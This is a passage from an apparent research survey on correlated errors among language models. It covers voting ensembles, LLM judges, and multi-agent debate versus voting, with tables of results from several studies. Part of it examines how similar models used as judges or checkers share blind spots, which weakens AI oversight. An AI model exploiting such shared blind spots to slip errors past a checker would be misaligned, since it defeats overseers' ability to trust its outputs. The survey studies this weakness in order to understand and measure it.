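Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined the two ideas in chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It uses the probabilities that each model gives to the options, so two nearly undecided models don't count as opposites just because their top choices differ. Let c_obs be the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. Let c_exp be the same chance for two independent models that give the correct option the same average probability and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. Then

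CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would. Suppose the two predictors that are each wrong 20% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.5, answer four-option questions with full confidence. Independent models would both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 1.3%, so c_exp is 65.3%. The correlated pair is both right on 72% and both wrong on 12%. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, c_obs is 79.2% and CAPA is 0.40. With the same error correlation, CAPA would be 0.54 if their wrong answers always matched and 0.31 if they matched only as often as random picks would.

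These measures all compare two models at a time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) instead counts the questions that every model in a group fails. Voting, or any other procedure that selects one of the models' answers, must get those questions wrong. Pairwise correlations don't determine how many there are. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions and every pair is uncorrelated. If the number of wrong models on a question is always zero or two, the three never fail together. If it is always one or three, they all fail on 25% of questions, even though every pairwise figure is the same.

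### From copies to different families

Chen compared repeated samples from one model with answers from six models of similar accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. The error correlation was 0.80 between samples from the same model and 0.42 between different models. At these correlations, the formula for the effective number of votes gives at most 1.25 votes for any number of samples from one model and at most 2.4 for any number of answers from different models. Combining three answers from different models was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than combining three from the best model. On a set of mathematics problems, where the different models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

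Averaging is more likely to help with numerical estimates, because an answer that is too high can cancel one that is too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested this in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* with Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too large has an error of 1.

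Two answers from the same model had an error correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two answers from different models. The typical team of thirty copies therefore had an error only 1.7% smaller than a single copy's. If each model's answers to a question had been as likely to fall above the truth as below it, averaging thirty of them would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%. For any given question, the copies' answers were independent of each other, as Bay and Yearick also found in their logs, but averaging them helped little because each model's answers clustered around a wrong value. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% relative to teams of copies, but no mixture did better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

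Models from the same family make the same mistakes more often than unrelated models but less often than copies of one model, though the size of the family effect varies a good deal. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports on 21 judge configurations, differing in model and prompt, that checked labels for products in online shops. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims. Their family comparison used probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer.

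| Measurement of error correlation | Samples of one model | Models of one family | Models of different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, MMLU-Pro, similar accuracy | 0.80 | – | 0.42 (any two models) |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, Fermi questions | 0.91 | – | 0.59 (any two models) |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro, 15 models | – | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Chen, mixture of easier questions | – | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Kohli, pairs of sentences | – | 0.44 | 0.39 |
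| *SynthAVE*, product labels | – | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, claims read by probes | – | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The rows use different tasks and models, so only figures within the same row can be compared reliably. The difference between copies of one model and different models is large in both studies that measured it. The difference between models from the same family and models from different families is smaller, and Fortuna and Bertalanič could not detect it. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93. Part of that fall comes from having seven judges instead of nine, but the average correlation among the seven also rose, to about 0.44.

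Kim and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects of sharing a developer and sharing an architecture. Their largest data set covered 349 models and 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, most with ten options. Two models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random picks, and every pair's rate was above its chance level. A shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to the rate, and a shared base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, the Stanford leaderboard behind the 60% figure, a shared developer added 2.2 points. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from zero.

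Lowering the correlation may also help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues define false agreement as two models both accepting a false claim. If each model accepts false claims at rate e, the earlier formula for joint errors, e² + ρe(1 − e), gives the rate of false agreement. With e at 20%, reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Leaving ρ at 0.36 and improving both models to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. With one type of probe, measured false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another, it was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so someone choosing a second model as a checker learns little from its family and would do better to measure the particular pair.

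### Accuracy brings different developers together

In Kim and colleagues' Helm data, accuracy had a larger effect than a shared developer on how often two models' wrong answers matched. When both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their wrong answers matched about 13.5 percentage points more often. In the Hugging Face data, the increase was 5 points.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group, so that similarity between a developer's successive versions could not produce the result. The more accurate groups had higher CAPA on both benchmarks. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and early evidence suggested that using an unusual architecture, Mamba, might not be enough to make models'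 mistakes diverse again.

Some of these models may have an undisclosed common origin. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong (about 22% of all questions). Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. Someone who used both because they came from different developers would have gained almost no independence between their errors.

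Both studies used models from early 2025 or earlier. Chen's pool of 67 models from 21 families included newer ones, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems without answer options, every model failed the same 17 of 330 questions, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. The excess over this prediction grew as Chen added models to the pool, as expected if there are a few questions that no model can answer. On hard programming problems, all 18 models tested failed the same 5 of 63. These counts are small, and the 95% interval for the mathematics figure runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

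In Kohli's study, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs, and their shared verdict was wrong on 9.1% of those pairs. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the pairs they agreed on. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the sampling temperature all left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18, while asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. A panel can still be useful even when its effective number of votes is low. In *SynthAVE*, 21 configurations together outperformed each individual judge, although they amounted to only about 2.6 effective votes.

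### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models without internet access 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This isn't directly comparable with the 60% from Helm, because the level expected by chance depends on how agreement is counted. If 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two models picking at random among the three wrong options would average 67%.

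The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5% of the questions. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3%, about 19 questions fewer. The vote beat the models' average accuracy of 75%, and only four models outperformed it. But a majority vote of 15 independent models with 75% accuracy would be right about 98% of the time. The actual vote fell far short of that because the models shared errors. It also fell short of the best model because the 11 weaker models could outvote the strongest four.

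At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but fifteen models guessing at random would include a right answer on 98.7% of four-option questions. The figure therefore isn't evidence that some model knew the law in each case, and it doesn't support Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the group has the answer but a vote can't recover it. Real models are far more accurate than random guessers, so their failure to cover more questions is a sign of how much their errors overlap.

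Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer. Claude Opus 4.5 was grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they took as evidence that capability matters more than developer. But they did not correct for accuracy. At the models' measured accuracies, Opus and Gemini would agree on 79% of questions even if their errors were independent, while Opus and Sonnet would agree on 71%, so the grouping would have come out the same way with no shared errors. The CAPA results are better evidence for the claim.

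### Wrong keys, tempting options and hard questions

Besides shared training data, mistakes in the answer key could also cause these correlations, because two models that give the right answer then appear to share an error. Fortuna and Bertalanič audited their key and flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly mislabelled, but removing them changed the average error per question by only 5.3%. Gorbett and colleagues still found an error correlation of 0.28 between models' written verdicts on simple statements, such as comparisons of two numbers, where the labels contain almost no mistakes. Marking can also go wrong, as when an early version of Chen's marking program misread long answers and got one model's accuracy wrong by 26 percentage points. Chen then marked everything again.

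Faulty questions matter most for the count of questions that every model failed, because that count is small. All 15 models failed the same five Colombian questions. The right option was "both" for one and "none" for another, a third relied on a document that the models did not receive, a fourth was ambiguous, and the fifth depended on a disputed doctrine. None is a clear example of a false belief about the law that all the models had learned. Fourteen models failed another question in which one option read "thirty percent (10%)".

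Kohli's answer key is the majority opinion of 100 people, so when people disagree, a model's "error" may be a defensible reading. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the effective number of votes rose from 2.18 to 2.67, which corresponds to the correlation falling from 0.39 to about 0.30. Ambiguity therefore explains some of the correlation, but most of it remains.

Models fail on the same questions even when they aren't given answer options, as with Fermi questions and MATH-500, so tempting wrong options can't be the main reason for these shared failures. They are still a plausible reason why models' wrong answers match on multiple-choice questions. Exam writers design wrong options to catch typical misunderstandings, and a model that half understands a question may choose the same one as other models.

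Chen tested the effect of answer options with 79 graduate-level science questions. When the options were removed, the number of questions that every model failed rose from 0 to 10, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. The options had hidden these joint failures because, in a large group of models, at least one is likely to pick the right letter by luck or elimination. However, five language models marked the free-form answers, so the count of 10 could include marking errors that those five shared.

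Difficulty is the hardest explanation to separate from the others, because models will fail together on questions that are harder for everyone, even if they have nothing else in common. Kohli simulated judges that voted independently but made more mistakes on items where people disagreed more. Their majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real panel. Dividing the items into three levels of difficulty explained 7% of this gap, and ten levels explained about 14%. Goel and colleagues also found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. In the Fermi study, all 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, which shifted their answers towards a million. This shared tendency explained 17% of the variation in a typical model's average error from question to question.

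Kohli's levels measure what people find difficult, though, so shared errors on a question that seems easy to people but misleads every model would still count as unexplained. Even if difficulty explained all the shared errors, that would not restore the lost information. In the 80/20 mix, all of the correlation between copies came from differences between questions, and it still made the vote less accurate. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy, because a model with different training may avoid a shared quirk but can't answer a question that is too hard for every model.

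Human answers provide a rough check on whether the questions alone explain so much correlation. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing from the 100 human answers to each question. The panels counted for 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the data set, while the nine models counted for 2.2 to 2.5. The comparison somewhat favours people because the majority human answer served as the answer key, but it suggests that the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the correlation between the models.

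### When the checker resembles the model it checks

When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong.

Goel and colleagues tested nine judges that marked 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions as correct or incorrect, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. Across all judges, the correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge, measured by CAPA, averaged 0.84. Much of this correlation arises because accurate models deserve higher scores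 and also resemble accurate judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, so models similar to the judge had an undeserved advantage.

Differences between models can be useful when one trains on another's labels. In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues trained small models on correct answers for a task, then trained larger models on the small models' labels for new examples. They used 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks with two possible answers each. On average, the larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small models' 79.2%. The larger models tended to gain more when they had been less similar to the small models beforehand. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

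This is what we would expect from Wang and Zhou's theory, since training on a teacher's answers changes little if the student already agrees with them. To look for the transferred knowledge, Goel and colleagues compared each student with a version trained on correct answers. On test questions where that version was wrong and the teacher was right, the student was right 42.2% of the time. They attribute this to complementary knowledge, which the teacher had and the student lacked. Because each question had only two possible answers, some of these successes could be due to chance differences between training runs.

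The evidence has other limits. Similarity varied much more between tasks than between pairs of models on the same task, so the experiment mostly compares tasks and provides less evidence about which teacher to choose. Goel and colleagues also dropped some weaker teachers whose labels had reduced the student's accuracy. They did not change a model's similarity while holding its ability fixed, which they say is necessary to establish cause and effect.

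### Questions nobody can mark

All of these measures need an answer key, including CAPA, whose correction for chance depends on how much probability each model gives to the correct option. They therefore describe questions that someone could already answer, while debate and pseudo-labels would be most valuable on questions that no one can yet answer. It isn't safe to assume that the same figures apply to those questions, because they vary with subject and format. Chen's average correlation was 0.53 on mathematics, 0.27 on programming and 0.25 on multiple-choice science, and universal failures rose from none to one in eight when the options were removed from the science questions. Chen found no universal failures among 130 of the multiple-choice science questions, but that is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%.

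Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", and asked the models about each separately. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, because both have accepted the false claim, whichever it is. The fraction of pairs on which this happens is a lower limit on the rate of false agreement.

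The method misses shared errors in which the models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The contradictions reveal 6 shared errors. In the other 4 pairs, the models reject the true claim, and without labels showing which claim is true, their verdicts look the same as correct ones. Gorbett and colleagues proved that without further assumptions, unlabelled verdicts can't raise the lower limit on shared errors or rule out that everything the models agree on is false.

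On three of the data sets, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair of models both accepted was false. Contradictions were enough to certify only 2% to 11% as false. The certified share shrinks as models become more consistent, so a result near zero may mean that the models share few errors or that they are consistently wrong together.

They also trained a classifier to use two models' internal activity to pick out false claims among those that both models accepted. Given one false claim and one true one, it ranked the false claim as more suspicious about 82% of the time on data like its training data, compared with 50% for guessing. On unfamiliar data sets, this fell to 64–66%. The classifier had to learn from labeled examples, and its accuracy on questions that nobody can label is unknown.

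## Experiments comparing debate with voting

When most of the models share an error, a vote can't correct it, but a debate might if one participant finds the mistake and persuades the others. Researchers have tested this on questions with known answers, but whether debate looks useful depends a good deal on what they compare it with.

### What makes a comparison fair

Comparing a debate's final answer with a vote among the debaters' first answers shows what the later rounds changed. But the debate uses far more tokens than the vote, so if it does better, the extra computation may be the reason. A stricter test compares the debate with a vote among independent samples that use the same total number of tokens.

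Sajjadi Mohammadabadi turns this into a rule. A debate is not worth running if an alternative does at least as well with no more resources. But to credit the debate with a gain, researchers must show that it beats an alternative that uses at least as many resources.

The two tests can give different results. In an experiment for *PACE*, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 questions from MMLU-Pro for three rounds, counting their first answers as the first round. The debate was right on 56.7% of questions and used 19,571 tokens per question, about as many as 22 independent samples. A vote among the five first answers was 0.8 percentage points less accurate but used 78% fewer tokens. A vote among 16 independent samples was right on 58.1% of questions and also used fewer tokens than the debate. Neither difference in accuracy is distinguishable from chance. For the larger vote, the 95% interval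 runs from 6.5 points in favour of voting to 3.5 points in favour of debate, so the experiment rules out a large benefit from debate but not a small one.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a placebo debate, in which each copy received messages about unrelated questions, cut or repeated to match the length of the real messages. These copies reached 55.0%, only 1.7 points less than the copies that read messages about the question they were answering.

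### Five copies on seven tasks

Choi and colleagues used the first kind of comparison. Five copies of a model each answered every question. These answers were counted as votes and also used to start a debate, in which every copy read all the others' answers. The table gives the accuracy of the vote and of the majority answer after two rounds of debate.

| Task | Qwen2.5 7B, vote | Qwen2.5 7B, debate | Llama 3.1 8B, vote | Llama 3.1 8B, debate |
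|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.0% | 76.0% | 89.0% | 82.0% |
| School mathematics | 94.0% | 88.7% | 87.3% | 79.3% |
| Professional medicine | 79.4% | 80.5% | 82.0% | 78.7% |
| Formal logic | 54.0% | 55.6% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| Continuing a text | 80.3% | 80.3% | 69.3% | 67.7% |
| Common sense | 83.0% | 85.7% | 78.0% | 72.7% |
| Labelling preferred replies | 48.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| Average | 76.9% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 69.3% |

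Debate scored about three points lower than voting on average for both models, but it scored higher in six of the fourteen comparisons and tied in one. Almost all of the gap comes from arithmetic and school mathematics. On the other five tasks, the average difference was less than a tenth of a point. The results are therefore better evidence that debate added nothing to voting on most tasks than that it generally made answers worse.

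The loss in arithmetic is strange, because one would expect debaters to recognize a correct calculation. After the debate, the Qwen group was right on 76% of the problems, while a single copy working alone averaged 81%. If the debaters had only imitated one another, these figures would have been about equal. The limit of 512 tokens per response may be part of the cause. When Batra and colleagues tried the same limit on a newer Qwen model, 28% to 50% of its responses broke off before the final answer. The older models may write less, but a debater that comments on four other solutions can also run out of space. In a smaller test with Qwen2.5 32B, the deficit in school mathematics almost disappeared, with voting at 94.3% and debate at 94.0%.

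Average accuracy fell with more discussion, from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five for Qwen, and from 69.3% to 67.6% for Llama. Letting each copy read only some of the others gave similar results to full debate. The worst arrangement, in which a central copy merged the others' responses in every round, was less accurate after two rounds than a single copy for both models.

Choi and colleagues then tried to improve the debate by giving the majority answer more influence. In one version, a debater kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In another, it adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both versions raised Qwen's average after two rounds to about 76%, just below the 76.9% from voting alone.

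A third version used the answer key to freeze any answer that was correct. After five rounds, Qwen's average reached 82.9%. So the debaters often produced the right answer at some point but didn't keep it. This version works only on questions with known answers, and it gives each debater several attempts at every question, so the gain doesn't measure how useful the discussion was.

### An audit of nine studies

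Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested whether this pattern holds more widely by collecting results from nine studies, including the one by Choi and colleagues. They cover 516 configurations of debate and related systems in which models read each other's output. Eight of the studies compared such systems with repeated sampling or with a single model on the same budget. Across 474 such comparisons, the multi-agent system was on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than the simpler method, and it was no more accurate in 74% of them.

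The earlier enthusiasm came partly from comparing multi-agent systems with a single answer. The audit found 123 cases in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer and the audited study also reported a vote of several samples. In 53 of these cases, the system did not beat the vote.

Multi-agent systems scored lower on average in all eight studies, by 0.7 to 7.3 points. By a rough estimate of sampling error, they were clearly behind in 171 individual comparisons and clearly ahead in 35, while the other 268 were inconclusive. The mean deficit shrinks to 2.9 points without the one study that supplied over a third of the configurations. It was 1.2 points in the two studies that gave both sides the same budget, although these studies also used different tasks and systems from the rest.

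Six of the nine studies were themselves sceptical audits, so they are not a fair sample of the field. We can't assume that a new debate system would lose 4.2 points, and under the audit's own statistical model, a new study could still find an average gain.

In one exception, a study by Tran and Kiela, multi-agent systems led by 7.7 points when both sides could use only 100 tokens for reasoning. From 500 tokens upwards, the single model led by 1 to 4 points. The multi-agent systems probably led at 100 tokens because the limit cut off a single chain of reasoning before it was complete, while several agents could at least produce several fragments. The ninth study, by Wunderlich and colleagues, is the only one where debate came out ahead on average. It used Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, and debate beat a vote by 1.3 points at roughly comparable compute.

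### What discussion does to independence

Batra and colleagues measured accuracy and also agreement between models, which affects how far a user trusts the answer. They compared three debating copies of a model with three that revised their answers alone, using a benchmark of 2,400 questions on knowledge and reasoning, moral judgement, and safety. Both groups had the same number of attempts, though the debaters had more to read.

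Their accuracy results are slightly more favorable to debate than those of Choi and colleagues. After three rounds, debate was 1.2 points more accurate than the first vote for two models and 0.5 points for the third, where the gain could be due to chance. These figures exclude numerical questions and any question on which a copy failed to give a readable answer. Including the questions with unreadable answers would have made the gain look like about three points, because such answers were most common in the first round and counted against the vote.

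| | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after debate, compared with the first vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers after debate, compared with revising alone | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Effective votes after twelve rounds of debate | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Effective votes after twelve rounds of revising alone | 2.10 | 1.70 | 1.77 |

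Llama copies were unanimously wrong on 19.2% of questions when they debated, compared with 11.8% when they revised alone, the largest increase among the models tested. *PACE* found a larger effect on MMLU-Pro, though it compared debate with first answers instead of revised ones. Five copies were unanimously wrong on 16.4% of questions after debating, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples.

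The effective numbers of votes in the table come only from questions on which the copies' first answers differed. Leaving out the questions on which they all made the same mistake from the start makes the copies look more independent than they usually are. Across all questions with a reference answer, copies that revised alone for three rounds were worth only 1.27 to 1.62 independent votes, and copies that debated were worth 1.07. Shared weaknesses had already removed most of the copies' independence, and debate removed nearly all of the rest.

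Debate removes disagreement that could warn a user that an answer may be wrong. After three copies of Qwen revised their answers alone for twelve rounds, they still disagreed on about 16% of questions, which someone could have checked by hand. After twelve rounds of debate, they disagreed on less than 1%, while unanimous wrong answers had risen from 8.8% to 13.7%.

Much of this agreement came from following the majority. When the first answers split two to one and the debate ended unanimously, the group chose the majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. For Qwen the figure was 76% whether the final answer was right or wrong, so Qwen debaters showed no sign of following correct majorities more readily than wrong ones. When the first majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama groups both ended up unanimous on its answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama when the copies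 revised alone.

Batra and colleagues also examined when a debater changes its mind. They took responses in which a copy had switched to a new answer and reran the model, forcing it to answer right after reading the messages, before it could write any reasoning. For Qwen, 65% of the switches made in debate had already happened at that point, compared with 22% of the switches made when revising alone. In many cases, then, the debater must have written its argument for the new answer after deciding on it. In tests with parts of the messages removed, the other copies' reasoning influenced Qwen about twice as much as their bare answers did, so the debaters weren't simply adopting the most common answer. A persuasive argument can change a debater's answer before the debater has checked the argument in writing.

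Some of the reference answers are judgements about morality or about when to refuse a request, so "wrong" doesn't always mean factually false.

### Gains when someone starts with the right answer

The average results don't show whether debate helps under particular conditions. To look for such conditions, *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides questions into three groups. In the first, the initial vote is right, so debate can only do harm. In the second, the vote is wrong but at least one debater has the right answer, which the paper calls recoverable headroom. In the third, no debater starts with the right answer. The net gain from debate is the number of right answers it recovers in the second group, plus any it discovers in the third, minus those it spoils in the first.

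Suppose the vote is right on 70 of 100 questions, and one debater has the right answer on 15 of the other 30. If debate corrects 6 of those 15, finds one right answer that no debater had, and changes 4 of the 70 right answers to wrong ones, the net gain is 3 questions. If it changes 7 to wrong ones instead, the net gain is zero. Because the vote is usually right, a low rate of spoiling right answers can cancel a much higher rate of correcting wrong ones.

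Qwen2.5 3B gained nothing from debate, which fits the martingale theorem, but with Qwen3 4B debate stayed ahead of the vote from round to round. Zhao and colleagues found larger gains in settings that started with more headroom. This is partly unavoidable, since debate can add little where the vote is already right. But it also suggests that debate mainly recovers correct answers that one of the debaters has already proposed, and seldom finds new ones.

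Qwen3 4B averaged 74.8% accuracy over eight sets of questions with ordinary debate, compared with 71.6% with a vote of twenty samples. The debate had four participants and five rounds, so both methods produced twenty answers, although the debaters also read each other's messages. Most of the lead comes from one set of 60 questions on morality, where debate scored 50% and voting 30%. Over the other seven sets, debate led by an average of 0.8 points. It led by 3.2 points on difficult science questions and was slightly behind on one of the two mathematics sets.

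The improvement was much larger on logic puzzles. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) used puzzles in which each player is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. Three different models each proposed a role for every player, then discussed the players one at a time and revised their proposals. The models then voted on each player's role, with a stronger model breaking ties, and a puzzle counted as solved only if every role was right. With four players, the share of solved puzzles rose from 17% before the debate to 69% after it. With eight players, it rose from 3% to 36%.

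These puzzles suit debate because anyone can test a proposed solution against the players' statements. But the first vote was an unusually weak baseline. On the four-player puzzles, the average model got all the roles right 35% of the time before the debate, twice as often as the vote did. This can happen when one strong model solves a puzzle and two weaker ones outvote it on some of the roles. At least one of the three models must have solved 35% or more of these puzzles alone, so part of the improvement may come from the others adopting its solutions. Wu and colleagues found that the strongest participant sets the limit on a group's performance. They didn't compare debate with extra samples or longer reasoning using the same amount of compute.

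In these debates, models usually failed to move from a wrong majority to the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash made this switch in 34% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30%, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made it in only 3.6% of cases in one team. These switches were rare, but they were more strongly associated with solving a puzzle than any other kind of answer change. In a regression over 745 debates, the accuracy of the first proposals was the best predictor of the final result. Early disagreement also predicted higher accuracy, while giving each player a second turn made no clear difference.

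### Different roles, weights and models

If debate needs a participant who starts with the right answer, making the participants less alike might help. The simplest way is to vary their prompts. Choi and colleagues gave five copies of Qwen2.5 7B different professional roles. The roles included a doctor and a psychologist for medical questions, and a mathematician, an economist and a lawyer for school mathematics.

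On the medical questions, the roles raised the vote's accuracy from 79.4% to 82.4% and debate's from 80.5% to 84.2%. In school mathematics, they left the vote almost unchanged at 93.7%, but debate fell from 88.7% to 80.3%. One possible reason is that different roles prompt a model to consider different symptoms of a case, whereas an economist is unlikely to notice anything in a sum that a mathematician would miss. With only two tasks, this is a guess. The roles can't add medical knowledge to the shared weights, but they may bring out knowledge that the standard prompt leaves unused.

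Zhao and colleagues added small random perturbations to one model's weights to produce a pool of slightly different versions, then picked a team whose members succeeded on different training questions. They tested one selection method that used known answers and another that used agreement instead. The teams proposed correct answers on more questions and had higher average accuracy than ordinary debaters. For Qwen3 4B, the team picked without known answers scored 63% on the morality questions, compared with 50% for ordinary debate. On the mathematics and science sets, however, it stayed within about one point of ordinary debate.

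Separately trained models should make less correlated errors, but that doesn't guarantee a better vote. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B on 250 questions, the error correlation fell by 0.175, but the vote improved by only 0.3 points. This was an exploratory test with one pair of models.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had pairs of other models decide whether each response written by GPT-4 contained a mistake. The responses included mathematics problems written to a specification and verdicts on whether a text supported a claim.

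Chen and colleagues first calculated how well a pair of models would do if it always chose the right verdict whenever at least one member had it. This would have removed 18% to 77% of the better member's errors, with larger reductions for models from different companies. These figures are less impressive than they look, because when two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right. Two models that flipped coins would each be wrong half the time but both wrong only a quarter of the time, so the same calculation would give a 50% reduction. The calculation measures how often the models differ, not whether they can work out which of them is right.

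They tested that with two forms of debate. In consensus debate, the models revised their verdicts towards agreement. In a collaborative form, each model had to support its verdict with exact quotations, add evidence the other had missed and concede correct points. One of the two models then read the discussion and decided. The table shows the F2 scores when GPT-4o mini, which scored 82.2 alone, worked with three different partners. F2 combines the share of mistakes a checker finds with the share of its reported mistakes that are real, with more weight on the first.

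| Partner | Partner alone | Vote of the two | Consensus debate | Collaborative debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.7 | 81.5 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.1 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Mistral Small | 55.0 | 70.1 | 75.0 | 79.2 |

When GPT-4o mini had a partner of similar ability, both forms of debate beat the vote and the better model alone. With a weaker partner, consensus debate scored below GPT-4o mini alone, because the stronger model often gave up correct verdicts to reach agreement. The vote is a weak baseline here, since two voters have no majority when they disagree. Chen and colleagues therefore also let both models vote repeatedly, up to 28 calls in total, and the score levelled off at about 82. Using the same number of tokens, collaborative debate also beat a vote of 14 samples from either GPT-4o mini or Llama. Over ten repeated runs, it beat the better single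 model by 2.1 to 2.6 points in the two closely matched pairings.

This is some of the best evidence that debate between different models can beat voting, but the F2 score makes it hard to tell how much better the checking became. If half of the responses contained mistakes, a checker that flagged every response would score 83. Under the F1 score, which weighs missed mistakes and false alarms more evenly, GPT-4o mini scored 74.9 alone and 76.3 in collaborative debate with Llama. GPT-4 wrote the responses but wasn't one of the checkers, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse it would have been at checking its own work.

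The collaborative method also can't correct a mistake that both models overlook at first, because it skips the discussion whenever their first verdicts agree. The gains were also less consistent on mathematics problems, where Chen and colleagues used two smaller models. Collaborative debate did no better than the stronger model on school problems. On 30 harder competition problems, it solved fewer than the stronger model with four or eight calls, but with sixteen calls it solved six problems and the stronger model solved four.

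### Debaters that each hold part of the evidence

Models may differ in ways that don't matter for the question. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi designed a test that gave the debaters different views, so communication could supply information that each of them lacked. The test follows the hidden-profile experiments of psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus, who studied groups of people whose members each knew different facts.

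Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the best of four candidates, each scored from 1 to 5 on ten equally important criteria. All the copies saw the same four criteria, which favoured a wrong candidate (the decoy). The other six criteria favoured the right candidate (the target), but each copy saw only two of them.

In one set of scores that fits the design, the decoy gets 5 points on each shared criterion and 2 on each unshared one, while the target gets 2 and 5. The target wins by 38 to 32 over all ten criteria. But a copy that sees only its own six criteria scores the decoy ahead by 24 to 18. If it learns two of its four missing criteria from the other copies, the candidates tie at 28, so it needs at least three to put the target ahead.

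| Method | Right candidate chosen | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of five copies with partial evidence | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote of thirty samples with partial evidence | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Debate with partial evidence | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Placebo debate with partial evidence | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Guessing at random | 25.0% | – |
| One copy with all the evidence, answering once | 92.5% | 777 |

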